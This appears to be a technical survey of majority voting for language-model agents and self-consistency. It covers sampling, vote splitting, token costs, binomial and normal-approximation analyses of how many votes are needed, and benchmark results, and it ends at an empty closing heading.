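# Diminishing returns from sampling more candidates when language-model agents choose actions by majority vote

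## What an agent votes on at each step

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking on a web page, running a command or searching a database. The model's output is partly random, so it can propose different actions when asked twice in exactly the same situation. In majority voting, the program asks the model for the next action several times and carries out the most common proposal. Each proposal is called a candidate, and developers choose the number of candidates per step, N. More candidates require more computation, and past some point they add little to the agent's success or even reduce it.

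### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program combines the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

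Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a method for prompting agents, give the same loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context is

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The context holds everything that has happened so far, so at step 4 the model reads any mistake made at step 3. ReAct also has the model write "thoughts", which are reasoning that enters the context but changes nothing outside it. This free text comes before the action and can differ between candidates that choose the same action.

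In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) measured step-by-step voting on an agent of this type. Its model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the task, its own earlier reasoning and actions, and a cleaned copy of the current page's HTML. It must then pick one of eight actions: click, type text, hover, scroll, choose from a dropdown menu, search, go back, or exit with an answer. The program numbers every element on the page, so an action can be written as briefly as `click(15)`. If the model names an element that does not exist, the program returns an error message, and the model can retry up to five times.

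### Sampling and the greedy action

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, here $\theta$, controls how even the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\theta)}.$$

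A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one concentrates it on the top tokens. Many systems also cut off the unlikely tail with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) combines a temperature of 0.8 with a nucleus limit of 0.9 to get varied reasoning before a vote.

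At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and the resulting action is the greedy action. It should be the same every time, but commercial services still return varying outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and therefore their sum.

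The greedy action can differ from the leading action, the one the model proposes most often. Suppose a model can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely opening always ends in a scroll, and the other two always end in a click on the same link. Greedy decoding follows the most likely opening and scrolls. Sampling produces the click 60% of the time, so with enough candidates the click wins the vote. Voting can help if the click is right, but it hurts if the scroll is right. If every line of reasoning ends in the same action, voting makes no difference.

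On many recent models, a developer cannot request the greedy action. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a request sets temperature to anything but its default. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, according to Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's guide. A user-compiled table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings. The setting does work on Gemini 3, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that values below 1.0 can cause looping or worse results. Default sampling is still random, so voting remains possible on models that don't allow greedy decoding, but the baseline for judging a vote is then one sampled action (N = 1). Anyone comparing published results has to check whether the researchers used that baseline or the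 greedy action.

### The vote

Step voting, as Lee and colleagues set it up, runs like this:

1. The program sends the same context to the model N times and receives N candidates.
2. It parses each candidate into a structured action, meaning the action's name, its target and any text to enter. The reasoning plays no part in the count.
3. It groups candidates that amount to the same action, which in this agent is the job of a separate language-model call.
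4. It counts the candidates in each group. If $n_t(a)$ of them propose action $a$, the vote share of $a$ is $p_t(a) = n_t(a)/N$.
5. It executes the action with the largest vote share, whether or not that share is above one half.
6. It adds the action and the new observation to the context and starts again with N fresh candidates.

Nothing happens on the website until the fifth item. The program discards the losing candidates, so the agent never observes their results. The software documentation *Action Sampler* describes a ready-made component for this procedure, which queries an agent several times in parallel, ten by default, and returns the most common action.

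The developer also needs a rule for ties. If the program breaks ties at random, a vote needs at least three candidates to have any effect. With N = 2, an action sampled with probability $p$ wins with probability $p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2p(1-p) = p$, the same as with a single candidate.

Here is one invented step. The task is to find the opening hours of a museum's print room, and the agent is on the museum's home page. Element 7 is a link labelled "Visit" and element 15 is the search box. With N = 5 the model proposes:

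| Candidate | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | `search(15, "print room opening hours")` |
| 2 | `click(7)` |
| 3 | `search(15, "Print Room opening hours")` |
| 4 | `click(7)` |
| 5 | `search(15, "opening hours print room")` |

A program that compares the candidates as raw text finds four different actions. The click has two votes and each search has one, so the program clicks. This is vote splitting, in which an action loses votes because equivalent versions of it are counted separately. A program that groups the three searches counts three votes against two and searches instead. The search then has a vote share of 0.6 and a margin, or lead over the runner-up, of 0.2. If one of the three searches had been a click, the click would have won.

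Both counts measure how much the model's samples agree, not which action is right. If the museum's search box covers only the catalogue of its collection, the search returns a page of etchings, and either of the two outvoted candidates would have been a better choice. Voting helps to the extent that agreement is correlated with correctness at that step.

Many steps are much less contested than this one. In one run that Lee and colleagues recorded, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten candidates proposed scrolling down, which was correct because the category was below the visible part of the page. A single candidate would very probably have proposed the same action.

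### Actions, answers and whole runs

Voting on the next action borrows from self-consistency, an older method in which a model reasons through the same question several times and the most common final answer wins. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports clear gains over a single greedy reasoning path on arithmetic and commonsense questions. Yao and colleagues used self-consistency, with 21 samples at temperature 0.7, as a baseline for their agent. Each sample in self-consistency is a complete attempt at the problem, and there is no environment to act on, so a wrong sample affects only the vote.

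An agent can also carry out the whole task several times and vote on the final answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other ways of choosing between runs on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one run to four raised coverage, the chance that at least one run is right, by roughly half on average. The success rate of the selection methods stayed below coverage throughout, and in some cases it fell as the number of runs grew.

 

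Candidates for one action all start from the same context, so they share any errors the agent has already made. Complete runs can diverge at the first step and lead to different pages from then on, so they are more varied, and a later run may avoid an earlier run's mistake. But each complete run also carries out its actions, so five runs of a task that ends in a purchase can result in five purchases unless the developer runs them on copies of the site. Voting over runs also requires answers to compare, and a task such as cancelling an order changes the account without producing an answer.

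Results from one setting therefore may not hold in another. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) illustrates how much it can matter whether an agent selects among complete runs or among options at each step. The team ran GPT-4.1 on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search and file handling. A single run scored 55.8%. The score rose to 63.0% when a language model read four complete runs and picked the best, and to 58.8% when a language model picked the best of four options at every step. A majority vote over four complete runs scored 56.8%, a gain of about two questions that could easily be chance. The team did not test a majority vote at each step, so these figures don't show how well one would work.

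### What the votes cost

An agent that samples N candidates at each of T steps makes N × T model calls, plus any calls for grouping the candidates. Sampling ten candidates at each of twelve steps takes 120 calls, compared with 12 for an agent that samples once per step.

Most of the tokens a web agent uses are input, because the model processes the whole page again for every candidate but writes only a little reasoning and one short action. Lee and colleagues counted both input and output tokens on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, with an average of 17.4 steps.

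| Candidates per step | Tokens per task, WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 169,000 |
| 5 | 460,000 | 888,000 |
| 10 | 920,000 | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |

The totals grow almost in proportion to N. Dividing the first row by the number of steps gives about 10,000 tokens per call on both benchmarks.

Prompt caching can make the bill grow more slowly than the token count. Bolin explains that a provider can reuse its computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, and Daniel Vaughan's *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving on input tokens at up to 90%. Step voting suits caching because the N prompts at a step are identical. For example, if written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, as they do at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, a call that reads 10,000 tokens and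 writes 500 costs as much as 12,500 read tokens. Ten such calls cost as much as 125,000 read tokens without caching. If nine of the ten get the full 90% discount on their input, the total falls to 44,000, about 3.5 times the price of one call.

That is close to the best case. The discount applies only to prompt tokens, and only if the provider has already stored the prompt when the later calls arrive. Anthropic bills a model's hidden reasoning as output, so if a model writes 4,000 tokens before each action, ten candidates cost about 7.3 times as much as one, even with perfect caching. Waiting time is a smaller problem because the calls can run in parallel, in which case the step takes as long as the slowest call.

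On WebArena-Lite, Lee and colleagues found that task success, the share of whole tasks the agent completes, rose from 38.8% with one candidate per step to 43.2% with ten, and was 43.0% with twenty. Going from ten to twenty used about 900,000 more tokens per task without improving success. On Online-Mind2Web, where they ran each setting only once, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty. A developer can check the agent's logs to see how often later candidates change the action that earlier ones had chosen. If they almost never do, the agent is sampling too many candidates at those steps. If they do, the developer needs to test the agent on whole tasks to find out whether the new actions are better.

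## Predicting when more votes change the decision

The result of a vote at one step depends on the number of candidates, N, and on how likely the model is to propose the right action and each of the alternatives. These numbers are enough to calculate how often the right action wins, and at which steps a sixth or a twentieth candidate would make a difference. The Marquis de Condorcet published this calculation in 1785, in an essay on how often majority decisions are correct.

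### Two possible actions

Suppose only two actions are plausible at a step, one right and one wrong. Each candidate proposes the right one with probability $p$, independently of the other candidates. With an odd N, the right action wins if more than half of the candidates propose it, so its chance of winning is

$$S_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

For N = 3 this is $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, which gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648 when $p$ is 0.6. Larger votes come out as follows:

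| N | Step success if p = 0.6 | Step success if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
| 15 | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

The two columns add up to one in every row. The count treats both actions alike, so a larger N raises the chance of choosing whichever action the model is more likely to sample. The table omits even values of N because, if the program breaks ties at random, four votes succeed exactly as often as three, and six as often as five.

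The size of each improvement has a simple explanation. Two extra votes can reverse a result only if one action was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. Adding up the reversals in each direction, with $m = (N+1)/2$, gives

$$S_{N+2}(p) - S_N(p) = \binom{N}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1).$$

The last factor determines whether each extra pair of votes raises accuracy, which happens when $p$ is above one half, or lowers it, which happens when $p$ is below one half. The curve for a single step of this kind therefore never changes direction. The factor $[p(1-p)]^m$ determines how quickly the changes shrink. At $p$ = 0.97, going from one vote to three adds 0.027, the next pair adds 0.002, and later pairs add almost nothing. At $p$ = 0.6, the first pair adds 0.048, and the pair that takes N from 23 to 25 still adds 0.010. Returns therefore diminish fastest at steps where the model is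 already nearly always right.

### More than two actions

An agent usually has several plausible actions, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose the model proposes the right action with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong actions with probability 0.2. With random tie-breaking, step success rises from 0.400 at N = 1 to 0.448 at N = 3, 0.509 at N = 5 and 0.559 at N = 7. Success fell in the two-action case with the same 0.4 because the wrong votes all went to one action with probability 0.6, instead of being split among three less likely ones.

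As N grows, each action's vote share approaches the probability that the model proposes it, so the leading action almost always wins, whether or not it is right. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the accuracy of majority voting over a set of questions converges exponentially to the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. For agents, step success therefore approaches the share of steps at which the leading action is right, and adding votes does not raise this limit.

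The leading answer is often wrong, at least in mathematics. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, took nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For most of these problems, the right answer never appeared among the nine samples, so voting could not have discarded it. But on 6.6% of all problems, for both models, the right answer appeared and was outvoted. On those problems, a single sample would have had some chance of being right, while a large vote has almost none.

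In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed such a decline. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and took a majority vote over up to 30 samples. Accuracy on problems 1 and 5 rose with the number of samples and then levelled off. On problem 3 it kept falling, because the model gives the wrong answer "2" more often than the right answer "4". They ran only five trials of each problem, so the exact shape of the curves is unreliable, but their direction matches the calculation's prediction.

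### How many votes a narrow lead requires

Write $p_*$ for the probability of the right action and $p_j$ for the probability of wrong action $j$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove a bound for each direction. If the right action is the leading one, then

$$\Pr(\text{right action wins}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_j e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_*}-\sqrt{p_j}\right)^2},$$

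and if some wrong action $j$ is more probable than the right one, then

$$\Pr(\text{right action wins}) \;\le\; e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{p_*}\right)^2}.$$

As N grows, the first expression approaches one and the second approaches zero, both exponentially. Li and Long give a slightly tighter version, in which $-\log(1-x)$ replaces the squared difference $x$ in the exponent.

Exponential convergence can still be slow. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the exponent is only about 0.02 per vote. The bound guarantees 95% success at N = 149, whereas the exact formula reaches 95% at N = 67. Bounds like these show how the number of votes needed grows, but they overestimate it too much to be useful for choosing N.

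The number of votes needed to reliably select the most probable action depends mainly on the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest action probabilities. After $N$ votes, the leading action is ahead of the runner-up by $N\Delta$ votes on average, while random variation in that lead grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, so the lead exceeds the noise once $N$ is greater than roughly $1/\Delta^2$. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the right answer is the most probable one, a vote with $2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples fails with probability at most $\delta$. It also proves that with $1/\Delta^2$ samples or fewer, there are cases where the failure probability doesn't shrink as the gap narrows.

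Halving the gap between two actions' probabilities roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to identify the more likely one. A 95% chance of success takes about 15 votes at a gap of 0.4, 67 at a gap of 0.2 and about 270 at a gap of 0.1. At a gap of 0.02 it takes nearly 7,000, which is too many to be practical.

For planning, a normal approximation is more useful than the bounds. *PETS* (2026), a framework for distributing a budget of samples among questions, approximates the success of a vote by a normal curve in $\sqrt{N}$, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If $p_2$ is the probability of the strongest wrong action and $\Delta = p_* - p_2$, the approximation is

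$$S_N \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{p_*+p_2-\Delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it gives 0.676 at N = 5, against an exact value of 0.683, and at N = 25 both are 0.846.

The number of votes needed depends on the denominator as well as the gap. At the same gap of 0.2, an action with probability 0.3 needs fewer than half as many votes to pull ahead of a competitor at 0.1 as an action at 0.6 needs against one at 0.4, because fewer votes go to either of them and the lead fluctuates less. Counting equivalent actions together can also widen the gap. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a formula for how much this reduces the number of samples needed. By that formula, the number falls to a ninth if grouping raises the right action's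 probability from 0.55 to 0.65.

### A mixture of steps

A real task contains different kinds of steps, so the average over all steps can behave differently from any one kind. Suppose an agent has two plausible actions at every step. It proposes the right action with probability 0.97 at easy steps (50% of the total), 0.60 at contested steps (30%), and 0.35 at misleading steps (20%), where the more likely action is wrong. The table gives the expected number of right actions per 1,000 steps.

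| N | Easy (500 steps) | Contested (300 steps) | Misleading (200 steps) | All 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | 180 | 70 | 735 |
| 3 | 499 | 194 | 56 | 749 |
| 5 | 500 | 205 | 47 | 752 |
| 9 | 500 | 220 | 34 | 754 |
| 15 | 500 | 236 | 23 | 759 |
| 25 | 500 | 254 | 12 | 766 |
| 51 | 500 | 278 | 3 | 781 |
| 101 | 500 | 294 | 0 | 794 |
| Limit | 500 | 300 | 0 | 800 |

Going from one candidate to three gains 14 correct actions overall. Contested steps gain 14 and misleading steps lose 14, so the net improvement comes from the easy steps, where a single sample is wrong 3% of the time and a vote of three almost never is. A developer could easily mistake this improvement for better handling of the agent's difficult decisions.

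The easy steps add no more right actions after that. Between N = 3 and N = 15, the contested steps gain 42 right actions and the misleading ones lose 34, so the total barely changes. An agent log from this range would show many decisions changing as N grows, with almost as many getting worse as getting better.

Beyond N = 15, few right actions remain to be lost on the misleading steps, and the contested steps continue to improve, so the total rises again towards 800. Raising N from 5 to 25 takes five times as many model calls and gains only 14 right actions per 1,000 steps. The difference between N = 5 and N = 9 is under three steps in 1,000, which is too small for most tests to detect.

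At N = 5, the vote picks something other than the leading action at 142 of the 1,000 steps, and an unlimited number of votes would reverse all 142 decisions. At 95 of these steps, all contested, the reversal would correct a mistake, while at the other 47, all misleading, it would replace a correct action that had won by luck.

Votes measure only agreement, so a developer can't use them to tell a contested step from a misleading one. To estimate the shares in the table, the developer needs steps where the right action is known.

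### How an average can rise and then fall

With a small change to the mixture, adding votes can reduce the number of right actions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 steps move from the contested group to the misleading group, so that each has 250. The expected number of right actions rises from 722.5 at N = 1 to 731.1 at N = 3, then falls to 725.0 at N = 15. It then rises towards a limit of 750, but doesn't regain its N = 3 level until N = 39. For this agent, three candidates are the best choice unless the developer can sample about forty.

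*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of such curves for majority votes on single questions. It calls a question easy if the right answer is the model's most probable one, and hard if a wrong answer is more probable. By this definition, the contested steps above are also easy. More votes raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones. Average accuracy on a mix of easy and hard questions can therefore rise and then fall, even though accuracy on a single question with two possible answers never does.

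Their main case has two possible answers. A share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with probability $p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2}$ of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with probability $p_2 < \tfrac{1}{2}$. By the formula for two extra votes, accuracy increases from N to N + 2 exactly when

$$\alpha\,(2p_1-1)\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^m \;>\; (1-\alpha)\,(1-2p_2)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^m, \qquad m = \tfrac{N+1}{2}.$$

The left side is the gain on easy questions and the right side is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as N grows, and the one whose probability is further from one half shrinks faster. For accuracy to rise and then fall, the gain must be larger at the start ($m = 1$) and must shrink faster, which requires $p_1 + p_2 > 1$. This means the model picks the right answer fairly reliably on easy questions, so their gains come early, and picks the wrong answer only slightly more than half the time on hard ones,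 so their losses continue as N grows. The theorem printed by Chen and colleagues reverses the condition on $\alpha$, but the best values of N in their table fit the version given here.

Setting the two sides equal gives the best number of votes:

$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)},$$

which one can round to the nearest odd number. Take 40% easy questions with $p_1$ = 0.85 and 60% hard ones with $p_2$ = 0.4, one of the combinations in their table. The formula gives 2.7, so three votes. Accuracy is 0.580 with one vote, 0.587 with three, 0.580 with five and 0.558 with nine, and it continues down to 0.40. The best possible gain from voting is less than one percentage point here, and a developer who picked a large N to be safe would lose up to 18 points.

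If $p_1 + p_2$ is below one, the losses can instead come before the gains, so accuracy can dip before it rises. Someone who compared only N = 1 with N = 3 would then reject voting, although a larger vote might have helped.

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on 15 artificial mixtures, estimating $\alpha$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ from 100 sampled questions each time. The predicted best N ranged from 1 to 30 and matched the observed best N in all 15 cases. Because they generated the data from the same two-type model, the result shows that 100 questions can be enough to estimate the parameters, but not that real tasks fall into two types. The version of the earlier mixture with 250 contested and 250 misleading steps has three types, and its curve changes direction twice.

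Their evidence from real questions is more persuasive on the mechanism. They asked GPT-3.5 to judge the 500 claims in the development set of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. When they separated the claims by whether the right verdict was the model's most probable answer, accuracy rose steadily on the claims where it was and fell steadily on the rest. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote almost always gets that claim wrong.

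### Assumptions, and what correlation changes

These calculations assume that the candidates at a step are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Separate calls with the same context and fresh randomness should come very close to this, because no call's output affects another's. The assumption fails if a cache returns a stored response, if one call generates all the candidates as a list, or if the context for later candidates includes earlier ones.

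Correlation between candidates makes a vote behave more like a single sample, as a simple model shows. Suppose that with probability $c$ all N candidates are copies of one draw, and that otherwise they are independent. Step success is then $c\,p + (1-c)\,S_N(p)$. With $p$ = 0.6 and $c$ = 0.3, five votes succeed 65.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for independent votes, and success approaches 88% instead of 100% as N grows. Copying helps at misleading steps, where the most likely answer is wrong. With $p$ = 0.35 and the same $c$, success falls toward 10.5% instead of zero.

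Another sort of correlation appears even when every draw is independent. Across a whole set of steps, the candidates at any one step tend to be right together or wrong together, simply because some steps are easier than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express this correlation as

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

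where $p_k$ is the probability of a right answer on item $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all items. They also prove that, with two possible outcomes, the difference between the limit of voting and the accuracy of a single sample is at most $2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is near one, the model is nearly always right on some items and nearly always wrong on the others, and votes have little to change.

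In the original mixture, $\rho$ is 0.32 and the cap on the gain is 0.26, about four times the actual limit of 0.065. The cap can rule out a large gain but can't show that one will occur. The mixture table already accounts for this correlation because it treats the three kinds of step separately, so its figures need no further correction. Entering the average, $p$ = 0.735, into Condorcet's formula is a mistake, because the formula then predicts a success rate of 88% at N = 5, whereas the mixture gives 75%.

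Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how well treating votes as independent draws explains real voting curves. They used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, five sets of mathematics, science and knowledge questions, and up to 30 votes. From up to 90 answers per question, they estimated how often each model gives each answer, then simulated votes of every size. Predicted and measured accuracy differed by an average of 0.48 percentage points over 650 combinations of model, question set and N. The estimates and the largest measured votes used the same answers, so the test was easier than forecasting on fresh data. The result still supports calculating the voting curve from each question's answer distribution instead of running every value of N.

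Those were single answers to fixed questions, and an agent's steps differ in two ways. The calculations count exactly one action as right, but at some steps several actions would work, and they split the vote. The calculations also hold the context fixed, whereas in a running agent the winning action at one step determines the model's input at the next. Changing N can therefore change the mix of easy, contested and misleading steps that the agent faces later.

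## Expectations from self-consistency on single answers

Most of the evidence for majority voting comes from questions with one correct answer, and the first reported gains were large. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* tested Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled reasoning paths. Voting also added 12.5 percentage points on AQuA, another maths set, but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

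### Where the early gains fell

The Google team measured accuracy with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 paths, averaging ten runs at each size. Accuracy kept rising up to 40 paths, but in most cases it levelled off quickly, and the team suggested 5 or 10 paths as a way to get most of the gain. They published the PaLM-540B curve only as a plot. For UL2-20B, a much smaller model, they also printed the first part of the curve:

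| Method | Accuracy on AQuA (%) | Accuracy on MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| 1 sampled path | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| 5 sampled paths | 24.9 | 11.3 |
| 10 sampled paths | 25.3 | 12.3 |

On AQuA, going from one sampled path to five adds 5.2 points of accuracy, while going from five to ten adds 0.4, which is well within the variation between runs. Much of the early gain only recovers the accuracy lost by sampling randomly instead of decoding greedily. Ten paths beat one sampled path by 5.6 points but beat greedy decoding by only 1.7. A steep start to a voting curve can therefore overstate the benefit of voting for a developer who could have used greedy decoding.

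### Why the right answer won

One GSM8K problem shows how self-consistency works. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. The greedy answer was $14, because the model multiplied the price by the seven eggs she uses instead of the nine she sells. Five sampled paths gave $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18. The three correct paths did the arithmetic in different ways but agreed on $18, so that answer wins the majority vote. The other two made different mistakes that led to different answers.

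The Google team hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to agree on a final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. Their data fit this hypothesis, since the share of paths that agreed with the winning answer on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy. The method requires a program to extract each final answer and compare it with the others, which is easy when the answer is a number.

Voting helped less when the sampled reasoning paths could vary less. With ordinary written reasoning, voting over 40 paths raised the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7% on GSM8K. When the model wrote only short equations, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 6.5%. The model was also much less accurate with equations even without voting, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause.

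### Why voting levels off while coverage keeps rising

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took much larger samples. They trained Minerva, a version of PaLM specialised in mathematics and science, and sampled up to 256 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% with greedy decoding and 43.4% with a vote over 256 solutions.

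Voting reached 97% of its final accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and with 16 on GSM8K. If the MATH figure holds for the 62-billion-parameter model, the last 192 of its 256 samples added about 1.3 points. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, kept rising and reached 84.5% at 256 samples. Some of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. After checking a selection by hand, the team estimated that coverage without them was still above 68%.

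Their explanation is that voting and coverage depend on different parts of the model's answer distribution. A vote estimates which answer is most common, and once the estimate is reliable, more samples can't improve it. Coverage improves whenever a rare right answer turns up. Suppose the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The right answer appears at least once in 28% of sets of 16 samples, 73% of sets of 64 and 99% of sets of 256, but it almost never wins the vote.

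Minerva's most common answer was correct for 43.4% of MATH problems, and one of its five most common answers was correct for 64.9%. So on about a fifth of the problems, the model produced the right answer fairly often, but another answer got more votes. Sampling more answers would not help with most of these problems, but a selector that could identify correct solutions would.

### Small gains on newer models

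Newer models answer many old benchmark questions correctly at the first attempt, so voting has fewer errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples while using about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, the more capable Pro model scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

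Pro's gain looks larger when measured in errors. The extra samples removed four fifths of them, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, or from ten errors to two on 500 problems. Most of that reduction came from the first two extra samples. Whether the full gain justifies using 15 times the tokens depends on how serious an error is.

Loo also makes the stronger claim that extra samples can lower accuracy when a model already solves a problem reliably, because they add occasional errors that the selection step fails to remove. As evidence, Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around 10 samples and declined slightly beyond 15. However, the Flash-Lite runs covered only 250 questions, so each question is worth 0.4 points. The entire gain on HotpotQA amounts to one question, and the slight decline on MATH-500 could amount to one or two.

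The experiment also used an arbiter instead of counting votes. The arbiter is a language model that reads all the sampled solutions and picks an answer, with instructions to find the most consistent one. When votes are counted, a few stray errors almost never change the result. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, wrong answers make up a majority of 15 votes about three times in 100,000. But an arbiter reading 15 long solutions can choose badly even when nearly all of them agree.

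Arbiters sometimes perform much worse than a count. In *Just Ask One More Time!*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) drew 20 solutions per question from GPT-3.5-turbo and compared counting with two arbiter methods that look for the most common answer. On GSM8K, counting scored 80.3%, their own arbiter 82.4% and a rival one 76.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the rival scored 48.9%, far below both counting (79.0%) and a single answer (74.5%). Although they were promoting their own method and the model is old, their results show that the arbiter could have caused Loo's decline. The decline could also be due to chance, or to questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, so it isn't good evidence that counting more votes does harm.

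### Voting with unlimited samples

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) tested counting on a much larger scale in *Best-of-∞*. They collected at least 80 answers per question from each of 11 open-weight models and used the most common answer to estimate the result of a vote with unlimited samples. The questions came from MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options).

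Accuracy generally rose with N. In all 35 reported combinations of model and benchmark, the unlimited vote was more accurate than a single sample, by 0.3 to 23 points. On AIME 2025, with five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, counting scored 85.4%, while two methods that used the same model as an arbiter scored 82.9% and 81.3%.

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some problems. GPT-OSS-20B solves an average of 22.3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems with one sample and 27 with unlimited votes. Voting adds 4.9 expected solutions on the 27 problems where the right answer is the most common, and loses 0.2 on the other three because the model was almost never right on them. On one of the 27, only 20% of the samples were right, but the right answer was still the most common because the wrong answers were spread over many numbers.

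Wrong answers sometimes cluster on one value. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has 2025 as its least common multiple, and then for the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The correct probability is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128, which gives 237. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning gave that answer in 28% of its samples, but its most common answer was 60,671. Leaving the empty subset out of the total produces this number, because the fraction becomes 27,904/32,767. Many samples evidently made the same small misreading and then calculated correctly, so they reached the same wrong answer.

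### Harder questions and shared errors

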